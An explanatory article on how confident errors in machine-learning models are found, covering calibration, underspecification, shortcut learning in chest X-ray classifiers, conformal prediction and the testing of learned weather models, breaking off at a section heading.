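# Validating machine-learning models against data and physical theory: how confident errors are found

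## What verification, validation and a confident error are

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples. Its designers choose a general form, often a neural network with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training procedure adjusts these until the program's outputs closely match the examples. Scientists and engineers use such models to read medical scans, forecast the weather and predict how drugs bind to proteins. The usual evidence that a model works is an average over many test cases, such as the share of right answers or the typical size of an error. A model with a very good average can still be badly wrong on a few cases, without indicating that those answers are uncertain. To find such errors, a tester can compare the outputs with observations, check them against physical theory, examine the model's stated confidence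 in them, or prove mathematically that certain outputs cannot occur.

### Verification and validation

The terms verification and validation come from computational science, which has decades of practice in deciding how far to trust a simulation. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) adapts that practice to learned models in sixteen recommendations. It describes verification as checking whether a program solves its equations correctly, and validation as checking whether those equations are the correct ones for the intended application.

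To verify a program that computes how heat spreads through a metal plate, a programmer can choose a temperature pattern and work out which heat source would produce it. Given that source, the program should reproduce the pattern. Theory also gives the rate at which the error should shrink as the program's grid gets finer, so a slower rate points to a bug or to a grid that is still too coarse. To validate the program, someone has to heat a real plate and compare the measured temperatures with the program's predictions. The program may pass verification and fail validation, for instance because its equations leave out the heat that escapes into the air.

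Verification and validation are harder to separate for a learned model. Often there are no equations, only data, so Jakeman and colleagues say validation must also judge the training data. Theory seldom predicts how fast a neural network's error should fall as its training data grow, so the most useful verification test is usually unavailable. Developers mostly just score the trained model on examples kept out of training. Jakeman and colleagues consider this insufficient because a single score does not show how the error changes with more data or a larger model.

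In machine learning, the term "validation set" means something different. Developers commonly split one collection of data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set for the final score. All three come from the same source, such as one hospital and its scanners. Scoring the model on the test set is a held-out test, which estimates how well the model will do on more data of the same kind. External validation uses data from a different place, time or instrument. Its purpose is to check the model under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used, such as a new scanner, older patients or a warmer climate. A held-out test cannot measure the effect of a shift that is absent from the held-out data.

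### Whether a model of nature can be proved true

In the early 1990s the United States was studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for burying nuclear waste, and the case for its safety relied on computer models of groundwater. The Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can determine this for any model of a natural system.

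They begin by distinguishing closed systems from open ones. In a closed system, such as a proof in symbolic logic, definitions fix the meaning of every term and nothing outside the system can affect it. All other systems are open. Their example is a person who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty because the writer's mother has died. The statement was a true report of an intention, but it was incomplete. Groundwater models are incomplete in the same way, because they need the porosity and conductivity of rock that geologists have sampled in only a few places, usually at a much smaller scale than the model's cells.

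A good match with observations does not prove that a model is true, since more than one model can produce the same output. Two wrong assumptions may also cancel each other out, often without anyone being able to tell. Concluding from a match that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like inferring that it is raining because a writer who stays home when it rains is at home. A match does provide some confirmation, which grows with the number and variety of the observations. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies in which hydrologists checked earlier forecasts and found that none of the models had predicted accurately. Typically, either the underlying picture of the site was wrong or conditions had changed in a way the modellers had not foreseen.

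Oreskes and colleagues extend the verdict to artificial intelligence models in half a sentence, without argument. The extension seems right, and the problem is if anything worse for a neural network, because its many parameters give it more ways to match the same data. They make an exception for closed mathematical components inside a model, which can be verified. A trained network with its parameters frozen is such a component, because it is a definite function from numbers to numbers. Using formal verification, mathematicians can prove that a property of the network holds for every input in a stated range. Whether that range and property capture the real danger is again a question about an open system.

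Engineers reply that validating a model never meant showing it to be true. In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) calls a model valid when it meets specified performance requirements for its intended use. The modeller has to state the purpose, criteria and context beforehand, and validate the model again if the context changes. Rykiel accepts, citing Oreskes and colleagues, that agreement with data cannot show that the science inside a model is right. He also draws on the ecologist Hal Caswell's distinction between predictors and theories, under which the same model can pass as one and fail as the other. Jakeman and colleagues likewise ask whether a model is acceptable for its specific purpose, rather than whether it is universally correct.

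Much of this disagreement is about the word "valid", and it goes away if people always state what a model is valid for. Someone still has to decide what counts as adequate, and Oreskes and colleagues had already objected that a model judged adequate for complying with a regulation is only as good as the regulation. A more practical difficulty is that people often build models precisely to predict where no experiment could or would be done, as Jakeman and colleagues acknowledge. The model is then validated under one set of conditions and used under another, and extending the test results to the new conditions requires an argument that the tests themselves do not supply.

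### Confidence, calibration and confident errors

Many learned models are classifiers, which choose one label from a list. A neural classifier computes a raw score for each label, then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It chooses the label with the largest number, and that number serves as the model's confidence. It has the form of a probability, but the conversion does not guarantee that it matches how often the model is right.

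Calibration is that match. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. In general, if $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

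A finite test contains few predictions at exactly any one confidence, so testers sort them into $M$ bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7 or 0.9 to 1.0. For each bin $B_m$ they compute the accuracy, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin out of a total of $n$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

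Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.67. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.038. (Earth scientists also say "calibration" when they tune a simulator's parameters to measurements. That is a different activity, and "parameter fitting" is a clearer name for it.)

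A more accurate network can be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network of a 2016 design on a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence matched its accuracy. They suggest this happens because a network's training score improves when it puts higher probability on the right label. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its score by raising its confidence, and nothing in those examples penalises the excess. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that later work corroborated some of these findings. Developers can often reduce the excess confidence after training by rescaling the confidences.

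A confident error is a wrong output that a model gives with high confidence or without any sign of doubt. The second case covers models that report no confidence, such as a forecasting model that outputs only tomorrow's temperatures. Some confident errors are unavoidable. Even a calibrated model will be wrong, on average, in one of every hundred answers it gives with 99% confidence. A user who knows this can plan for the errors, provided they are not concentrated in particular kinds of input.

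Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions, all at 99% confidence, and 100 are wrong. Its accuracy matches its confidence, so its expected calibration error is zero. But suppose all 100 errors fall among 200 rare cases, such as scans of an unusual tumour. The model is right on only half of those cases, yet its confidence is still 99%, so a doctor who rechecked only predictions below 95% confidence would catch none of the errors. The overall calibration error hides this because the model does better than its stated confidence on the other 9,800 cases, where it makes no errors instead of the expected 98, and this offsets the 98 extra errors on the rare cases.

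Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, describe a medical version of the problem. Among patients to whom a calibrated model assigns a cancer risk of 0.6, there may be one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. They measure the damage with a known decomposition of a model's average error. When the error is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, it splits into three parts:

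average error = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

The grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases that share one score. The irreducible loss is the error from randomness that no model could remove. For the 10,000 predictions above, the average squared error is 0.0099. The calibration loss is zero. The grouping loss is 0.98 × 0.01² + 0.02 × 0.49², or 0.0049, and if the rare cases are coin tosses, the irreducible loss is the remaining 0.0050. The problem does appear in the decomposition, but as a very small number, because the rare cases carry only 2% of the weight. Nobody observes true probabilities, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss by dividing cases with similar scores into regions and comparing the regions' outcomes. A region that mixes rare cases with common ones hides part of the loss. Even so, they detected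 grouping loss in existing image and language models, notably under distribution shift.

One remedy is to require calibration within groups as well as overall. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) describes a range of requirements, from calibration over everyone, to calibration within a named group, to calibration for each individual. Individual calibration is generally impossible to achieve because each case happens only once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) studies an intermediate requirement called multicalibration, under which a model must be calibrated in every subgroup in a collection. The paper proves that a model meeting this requirement, up to a small tolerance, always exists and need not be much more complex than the descriptions of the subgroups. However, the guarantee covers only large subgroups that someone can specify, so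 a confident error may remain in a small subgroup that nobody has thought of.

In real models, the gap between confidence and accuracy can differ between groups of people. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports gaps from 0.017 to 0.116 for a model built from many decision trees, with people grouped by ethnicity and education. Among people with some college education, average confidence was almost identical for the "Asian/Other" category (0.561) and Black non-Hispanic people (0.560), but accuracy was 0.544 for the first group and 0.482 for the second.

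### What a clean test can show

A tester who suspects a weak spot can run more tests, but passing them only puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives $p$ of approximately $3/n$, so after $n$ trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula, for $n$ above 30, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a complication has shown only that the complication rate is probably under 10%.

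Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one trial fails, the 3,000 rises to roughly 4,700. The trials also have to be independent, so ten scans of one patient don't count as ten trials.

The bound holds only for the mix of conditions that the tester sampled, and the formula gives no bound for conditions absent from the sample. In the example of the 10,000 predictions, 2% are rare cases, so a random sample of 200 would contain about four rare cases and about two errors, which is the number of errors expected from a model with 99% accuracy. Even if the model were repaired, a tester sampling at random would have to test about 150,000 predictions to collect 3,000 rare cases. Testers who know what the rare cases are can look for them directly.

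### Underspecification

Machine learning has a counterpart to the non-uniqueness that concerned Oreskes and colleagues. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that score equally well on held-out data. The model it returns depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the parameters' starting values and the order of the training examples.

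Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, people pass on the disease at rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and only this difference can be estimated from early data. A disease with $\beta = 1.3$ per day and $D = 1$ day grows at 0.3 per day, as does one with $\beta = 0.4$ per day and $D = 10$ days. The early case counts look the same, but at the peak about 3% of the population is infectious in the first epidemic and about 40% in the second. More data from the same early weeks would hardly help to tell them apart, but outside knowledge would, such as clinical evidence on how long patients stay infectious.

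Neural networks behave similarly on a larger scale. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On the standard test, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points between models. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's standard score did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated images. Distribution shift commonly lowers average accuracy, but the wider spread between models indicates underspecification.

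A model's confidence can have the same problem. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues compared models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, which again differed only in their random seed. Two of the models had nearly the same calibration on each of the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type that was not in the training data. Good calibration on familiar equipment therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on new equipment.

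Differences between seeds also weaken claims that one model is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, treat the seed as a second source of uncertainty, alongside the limited number of test cases. A larger test set reduces the sampling uncertainty but not the seed uncertainty. In their simulations of medical imaging comparisons, where scores vary by 1 percentage point between seeds, a claim of superiority needs a difference of more than about 3 points to be safe. A difference of about 1 point is unreliable however large the test set. They took the 1-point variation between seeds from studies with only a few hundred cases, and expect less variation on larger test sets, except perhaps within subgroups.

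Choosing the random seed that scores best on one test set does not reliably give a model that scores well on another, even when the score counts mathematical proofs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) scores image classifiers by how often a proof shows that no sufficiently small change to a test image can alter the model's answer. For models that read handwritten digits, the correlation between seeds' scores on one test set and their scores on another was at least 96.6%. For models trained on the Mars Frost dataset, it was as low as 31.1%. Each proof covers only small changes to one image, so how often proofs succeed on other images has to be measured.

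### What data checks and theory checks need

Comparing a model with data requires trustworthy measurements of the cases that matter. These can be hard to get, because the cases that matter most are often rare, dangerous or in the future, where few or no measurements exist. Measurements also depend on inference, and Oreskes and colleagues call data "inference-laden signifiers of natural phenomena". For instance, an instrument that measures the chemical composition of a mineral has assumptions about interference and corrections built into it. A disagreement between model and measurement therefore shows that something is wrong but not where the error is, and both may contain the same error even when they agree.

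A theory check, or physical-consistency check, needs no measured answer. If a model of a sealed tank outputs more water at the end than at the beginning, the output is wrong, whatever the true level is. The tester can apply the check to any input, including conditions nobody has observed, but needs a law that applies to the case. If the tank leaks, for example, the tester has to count the water that flows out as well as the water inside. An output can also pass the check and still be wrong, as when a model conserves the total amount of water but puts it all at the wrong end of the tank. Many tasks, such as deciding whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, have no law of this kind.

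## Medical image classifiers: tests at new hospitals and the model's own confidence

A chest X-ray classifier takes a radiograph and gives a probability for each disease on a list. There is no physical law to check these answers against, so a tester can only compare them with diagnoses from doctors or laboratory tests, or look at the model's own confidence. In 2018, a comparison at a hospital system that had supplied no training data revealed errors that had not shown up in held-out tests.

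### Classifiers that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on radiographs from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested the networks on new patients from both systems and on patients from a third, in Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

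A network trained on radiographs from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those systems, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana. It also scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH ones. In nearly three quarters of the pairs that make up the pooled score, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the patient without it from the NIH, so a network can rank the pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this by ignoring the images and giving every patient their hospital's average pneumonia rate, which produced an AUC of 0.861.

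A second network, trained only to identify which hospital a radiograph came from, was right for more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the pneumonia networks used such cues, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems. When 5% of the patients from each system had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the two systems and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two systems and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is the study's strongest evidence because the design rules out most other explanations for the drop.

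The Indiana figures are imprecise. Only 39 patients there had pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885, and networks trained on a single system did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the system they were trained on. The labelling also differed between sites. At Mount Sinai, a program labelled the images from radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other two systems. This rule may account for part of the 34.2% pneumonia rate there.

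Training and using a model at one hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network perfectly distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues learned how the network could do this only when they looked through the images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored one department's images with black and white reversed.

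The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Many developers took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the collections perfectly separated the sick from the healthy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt one such classifier from 408 positive radiographs, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They trained another on images from the Valencia region of Spain, where the two groups came from more similar sources. The models had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out images, but 0.76 and 0.70 when each was tested on the other's data, losing about half and about 60% of their advantage over guessing.

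They then ran a perturbation test, which makes a change to an input whose correct effect on the output is known. Swapping the left-right markers of two X-rays should not affect the diagnosis. In one image of a patient without COVID-19, replacing the marker with one from a positive image raised the model's probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Only about 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised it more. Cropping out the markers would not have solved the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that models can also use an image's contrast and sharpness as shortcuts, since these depend on the machine and its settings.

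### Shortcuts that work at every hospital

An external validation reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new site. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks tested at hospitals they were not trained on can still recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. If more men than women have the disease at both the training hospital and the new one, a model can gain accuracy at both by recognising men.

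The best-known example concerns pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a classifier had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so a test at another hospital could give an equally good average. But a missed diagnosis matters most for the patients without drains, because nobody has treated them yet. To find this error, a tester has to suspect it and score those patients separately.

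### External validations in 2026

Recent validations often find much smaller drops in performance than the early studies did. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* tested five networks, trained on one large American collection, on two other collections. Their AUCs were 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points lower than in the corresponding internal tests. In *Multicenter Clinical Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Classification Model*, a classifier for images of the larynx had an AUC of 0.89 in its internal test, 0.85 on Greek patients and 0.88 on Spanish patients. Neither difference was statistically significant.

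*Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* reviews models that predict how oesophageal cancer responds to treatment. Between 2019 and 2026, the models' AUCs rose slightly in internal tests but fell in external ones. The models found 77% of the responding patients in internal tests and 73% in external ones, but the review rates the certainty of such pooled figures as very low.

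Averages also hide large differences between diseases. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, a clinical trial protocol, describes an external test on 1,092 chest X-rays. The model detected every pneumothorax but only 55% of atelectasis cases, in which part of the lung collapses. Its accuracy for atelectasis was still 81%, because most patients did not have the condition and the model was usually right about them.

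Few of these studies report much about confidence. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* is an exception. It tests a model that detects weak pumping of the heart from chest scans. At an outside hospital the model's AUC was 0.762, and the paper describes its calibration as stable because the Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.117. This is weak evidence, because about 17.4% of the patients there had the condition, and a model that gave every patient a probability of 17.4% would be perfectly calibrated yet have a worse score of 0.144. Calibration loss is only one part of the Brier score, so a study has to report it separately to show that the model's probabilities still match outcomes at a new hospital.

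### Rescaling the confidence and averaging several models

Once a classifier is in use, the correct diagnosis usually arrives late or not at all, and the confidence is the only warning a doctor gets. The simplest way to improve it is temperature scaling. The developer divides all the raw scores $f_k(x)$ by one number $T$, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_{l} e^{f_l(x)/T}}.$$

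With two labels and raw scores of 4 and 0, the confidence is 98.2% at $T = 1$ and 88.1% at $T = 2$. The developer picks the $T$ that maximizes the overall probability of the correct labels on held-out cases. Dividing by $T$ never changes the chosen label, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

Temperature scaling can correct a model that is overconfident in general, but it hardly helps identify which answers are wrong, because it lowers the confidence of right and wrong answers together. Kalita and Singh (2026) found in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that the chance of a right answer having higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.876 both before and after scaling. The temperature also depends on which hospital supplied the held-out cases. Zech and colleagues plotted actual pneumonia rates against predicted probabilities, where a calibrated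 model gives a line of slope 1. The slope was 0.047 for a network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at the NIH, and 10.4 for the reverse.

An ensemble takes more computing because the developer trains several networks with different random seeds. The developer then averages their probabilities and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. If five networks give a tumour probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20, the average is 0.61, whereas the first network alone would have given near certainty. The retinal models of D'Amour and colleagues, which agreed on familiar cameras and diverged on a new one, suggest that disagreement can be informative under distribution shift. But networks trained on the same images can all learn the same metal token and then give the same wrong answer. Kalita and Singh found almost no benefit from ensembles of five, which separated right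 from wrong answers with a score of 0.854, against 0.851 for a single model. The networks in each ensemble differed only in the last layer, however, so fully separate networks might do better.

### Abstention and the risk-coverage curve

A hospital can let the model answer when its confidence is high and pass the other cases to a doctor. To judge such a rule, a tester sorts the test cases by the model's confidence and lets it answer only the share with the highest confidence. That share is the coverage, and the error rate among the answered cases is the risk. Plotting the risk at every coverage from 0 to 100% gives the risk-coverage curve.

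Suppose a model misreads 80 of 1,000 scans and doctors have time to recheck 200. If the 200 least confident answers include 60 of the errors, 20 remain among the other 800, and the risk (the error rate among scans not rechecked) falls from 8% to 2.5%. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the 200 would include about 16 errors and the risk would stay at about 8%. Unlike the calibration error, the curve shows how much the risk falls with each extra hour doctors spend rechecking scans.

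The area under the curve is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better. Using plain confidence, Kalita and Singh's convolutional networks scored 0.004 on one set of everyday photographs and 0.174 on retinal scans. The area depends on both the model's accuracy and how well its confidence picks out errors, and these networks misread more than a third of the retinal scans.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification (2022)* compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets and found that none of the advanced methods consistently beat the model's ordinary confidence. The test images came from the same sources as the training data, so the results do not show which score works best at a new hospital.

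### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of one, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the true diagnosis. Suppose a hospital will accept sets that miss the true diagnosis in 10% of cases, and has 999 scans with known diagnoses that the model was not trained on. It proceeds as follows.

1. For each of the 999 scans, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model gave the truth a low probability.
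2. Sort the scores. With $n$ scans and an error target $\beta$, the threshold is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\beta) \rceil$, counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 1,000 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score.
3. For a new scan, include every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

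The guarantee assumes that the new scan is exchangeable with the other 999, meaning that every order in which the 1,000 scans could have arrived is equally likely. The score of the new scan's true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set misses the true diagnosis only if that score is above the 900th smallest of the old ones, which requires a rank of 901 or higher. The chance of this is 100 in 1,000. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor model will produce large sets.

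The 10% is an average over all patients. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 patients have common conditions, and the sets contain the true diagnosis for 855 of them but for only 45 of the other 100. The sets still reach 90% overall, but a patient with a rare condition has a 55% chance of getting a set that leaves out the true diagnosis. The hospital can compute a separate threshold for each type of patient, but it has to know the types in advance and have enough diagnosed scans of each.

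A new hospital breaks the assumption behind the counting. If its scanner produces images on which the true diagnosis scores above the old threshold 25% of the time, the sets will omit the true diagnosis for 25% of patients. A doctor may notice a problem if the sets become larger, but a model that is confidently wrong gives a small set containing only the wrong diagnosis. Recomputing the threshold for the new hospital restores the guarantee, but this requires scans from that hospital that someone has already diagnosed.

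### Inputs unlike the training data

A model may also receive images that none of its labels fit, such as images of a disease missing from its list. The usual defence is a detector that flags an image as unfamiliar when the model's confidence is low or when the numbers inside the network are far from those that training images produce. Confidence can be a very poor guide to whether an image is unfamiliar, and this has been proved for one common family of networks.

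Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, study networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every raw score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the input values.

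Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the line can't return to a region it has left, and it eventually stays in a single one. There the score for label $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants of that region and $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ is the weighted sum. The label with the largest $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ ends up with the highest score, and its lead over every other label grows in proportion to $\alpha$. With two labels, a lead of 2 gives a confidence of 88% and a lead of 10 gives more than 99.99%. The confidence therefore approaches 100% in almost every direction, unless some region gives two labels identical weights, which would hardly ever happen in a trained network.

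Temperature scaling does not help, because dividing the gap by $T$ only means the input must be roughly $T$ times further out to get the same confidence. Refusing to answer when confidence is low does not help either, because confidence is high for these inputs.

The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel brightness is bounded, so Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on real images. A network trained on ten kinds of small photographs, such as frogs and trucks, had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of those kinds and 80% on pictures of house numbers, for which every answer was wrong. They then trained it again to give low confidence on images of random noise and on the most misleading images near them. This lowered its confidence on house numbers to 26% without reducing its accuracy, but its confidence on photographs of 100 other kinds of object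 stayed at 76%.

The retraining worked on images that look nothing like the training photographs and failed on those that resemble them. A chest X-ray from a new hospital closely resembles the training X-rays, so it is one of the harder cases. A detector of unfamiliar inputs also doesn't show whether the model has read an image correctly, which is what a doctor needs to know. It may flag every image from a new scanner, including those the model reads correctly, and pass a familiar-looking image of an untreated pneumothorax that the model misses because no chest drain is present.

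### Stability under small changes

Another way to look for errors is to change an image slightly and see whether the model's label changes. Kalita and Singh tested whether this reveals errors that the model's confidence does not. They made six mild changes to each image: a 2-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a slight blur, and JPEG compression. For each image they recorded the share of changes that left the label the same and the average change in confidence, and combined the two into a consistency score. They ran 201 evaluations on three sets of everyday photographs and one of retinal scans, using several types of network.

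The table gives the chance that each score ranks a right answer above a wrong one. The last row gives the chance that the score ranks a clean image above one that an attacker has altered.

| Task | Consistency score | Ordinary confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on clean images, convolutional networks with a retrained last layer | 0.819 | 0.876 |
| Errors on clean images, transformers with a retrained last layer | 0.855 | 0.891 |
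| Errors on clean images, networks trained fully on the task | 0.904 | 0.920 |
| Altered images, smallest attack | 0.829 | 0.370 |

On clean images, the consistency score was worse in every family of networks and took 8 to 15 times as much computing. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, the share of unchanged labels separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.508, barely better than guessing.

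Kalita and Singh explain this with a short proof. A change to the image can flip the label only if the margin, the gap between the two highest raw scores, is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance the change moves the raw scores. Stability therefore depends on that distance and on the margin, which is already in the original output. Among answers with similar margins, the distance was about the same for right and wrong ones, so adding stability to the margin gave almost no new information.

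Consistency did help when the confidence itself was distorted. Under heavy noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points, and checking whether a slight blur changed the answer found errors better than the margin did (0.878 against 0.753). Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the answer changes, the noise probably produced the original answer. The benefit largely disappeared when Kalita and Singh used only examples of other kinds of corruption to combine consistency with confidence, so a hospital would need diagnosed examples of the specific corruption it wants to guard against.

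The consistency check also detected attacks in which someone invisibly alters an image's pixels to make the model confident in a wrong label. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but in these tests at most 9% of the attacks that best evaded it still changed the model's answer.

On the retinal scans, many wrong answers were stable. One typical network was right on 63% of the scans but kept its label under 91% of the changes. This was partly because the mix of conditions differed between the training and test data. In training, 47% of the scans were normal and only 8% showed drusen (small deposits under the retina), while the test data had equal numbers of each of the four labels. The network recognised only 12% of the scans with drusen, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers. It had learned how common each condition was in its training data, much as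 the pneumonia networks had learned the rates of their hospitals. Faint noise or a small rotation does not change those learned rates, just as it would not remove a metal token from an X-ray.

Correcting for a new mix of diseases is simple when that mix is known. Kalita and Singh took the ratio of each label's new frequency to its training frequency, and added the logarithm of that ratio to the label's raw score. Averaged over 33 runs, this raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53% and reduced the amount by which consistency exceeded accuracy from 0.264 to 0.162. But a hospital seldom knows the mix of diseases among its future patients. When Kalita and Singh estimated it from undiagnosed scans, the gap between consistency and accuracy fell only to 0.224.

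## Weather models tested against observations: average scores and record events

Weather forecasters can check every forecast within days, while hospitals often learn the correct diagnosis late or never. Learned weather models can therefore be tested on far more cases than medical classifiers. Several have beaten the best physics-based forecasts on average scores, but in 2026 researchers still disagreed about whether such models can forecast weather more extreme than any in their training data. The answer depends partly on how testers choose the cases and partly on which reconstruction of past weather they treat as the truth.

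### Training and scoring on a reanalysis

A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and solves equations of motion to find how it will change. A learned model instead uses a neural network to predict the state six or twelve hours later from the current one. Feeding each output back in extends the forecast to ten days or more.

To train the network, developers need decades of data on the complete state of the global atmosphere, which instruments alone don't provide. They use a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model to fill in the places and times without measurements. Most learned models train on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It gives temperature, wind, pressure and other quantities on a grid with cells about 28 km wide. *Artificial intelligence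 pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that developers also use reanalyses to evaluate learned models, and that physical models generally supply the starting state of each forecast. An error in the reanalysis can therefore enter both the model and the data used to test it, so the test will not reveal the error.

The usual score is the root mean square error,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i}},$$

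where $\hat{x}_i$ is the forecast for one grid cell at one time, $x_i$ is the reference value, and $w_i$ is a weight proportional to the area of the cell. Many learned models also train by minimising the squared error.

### The records of 2020

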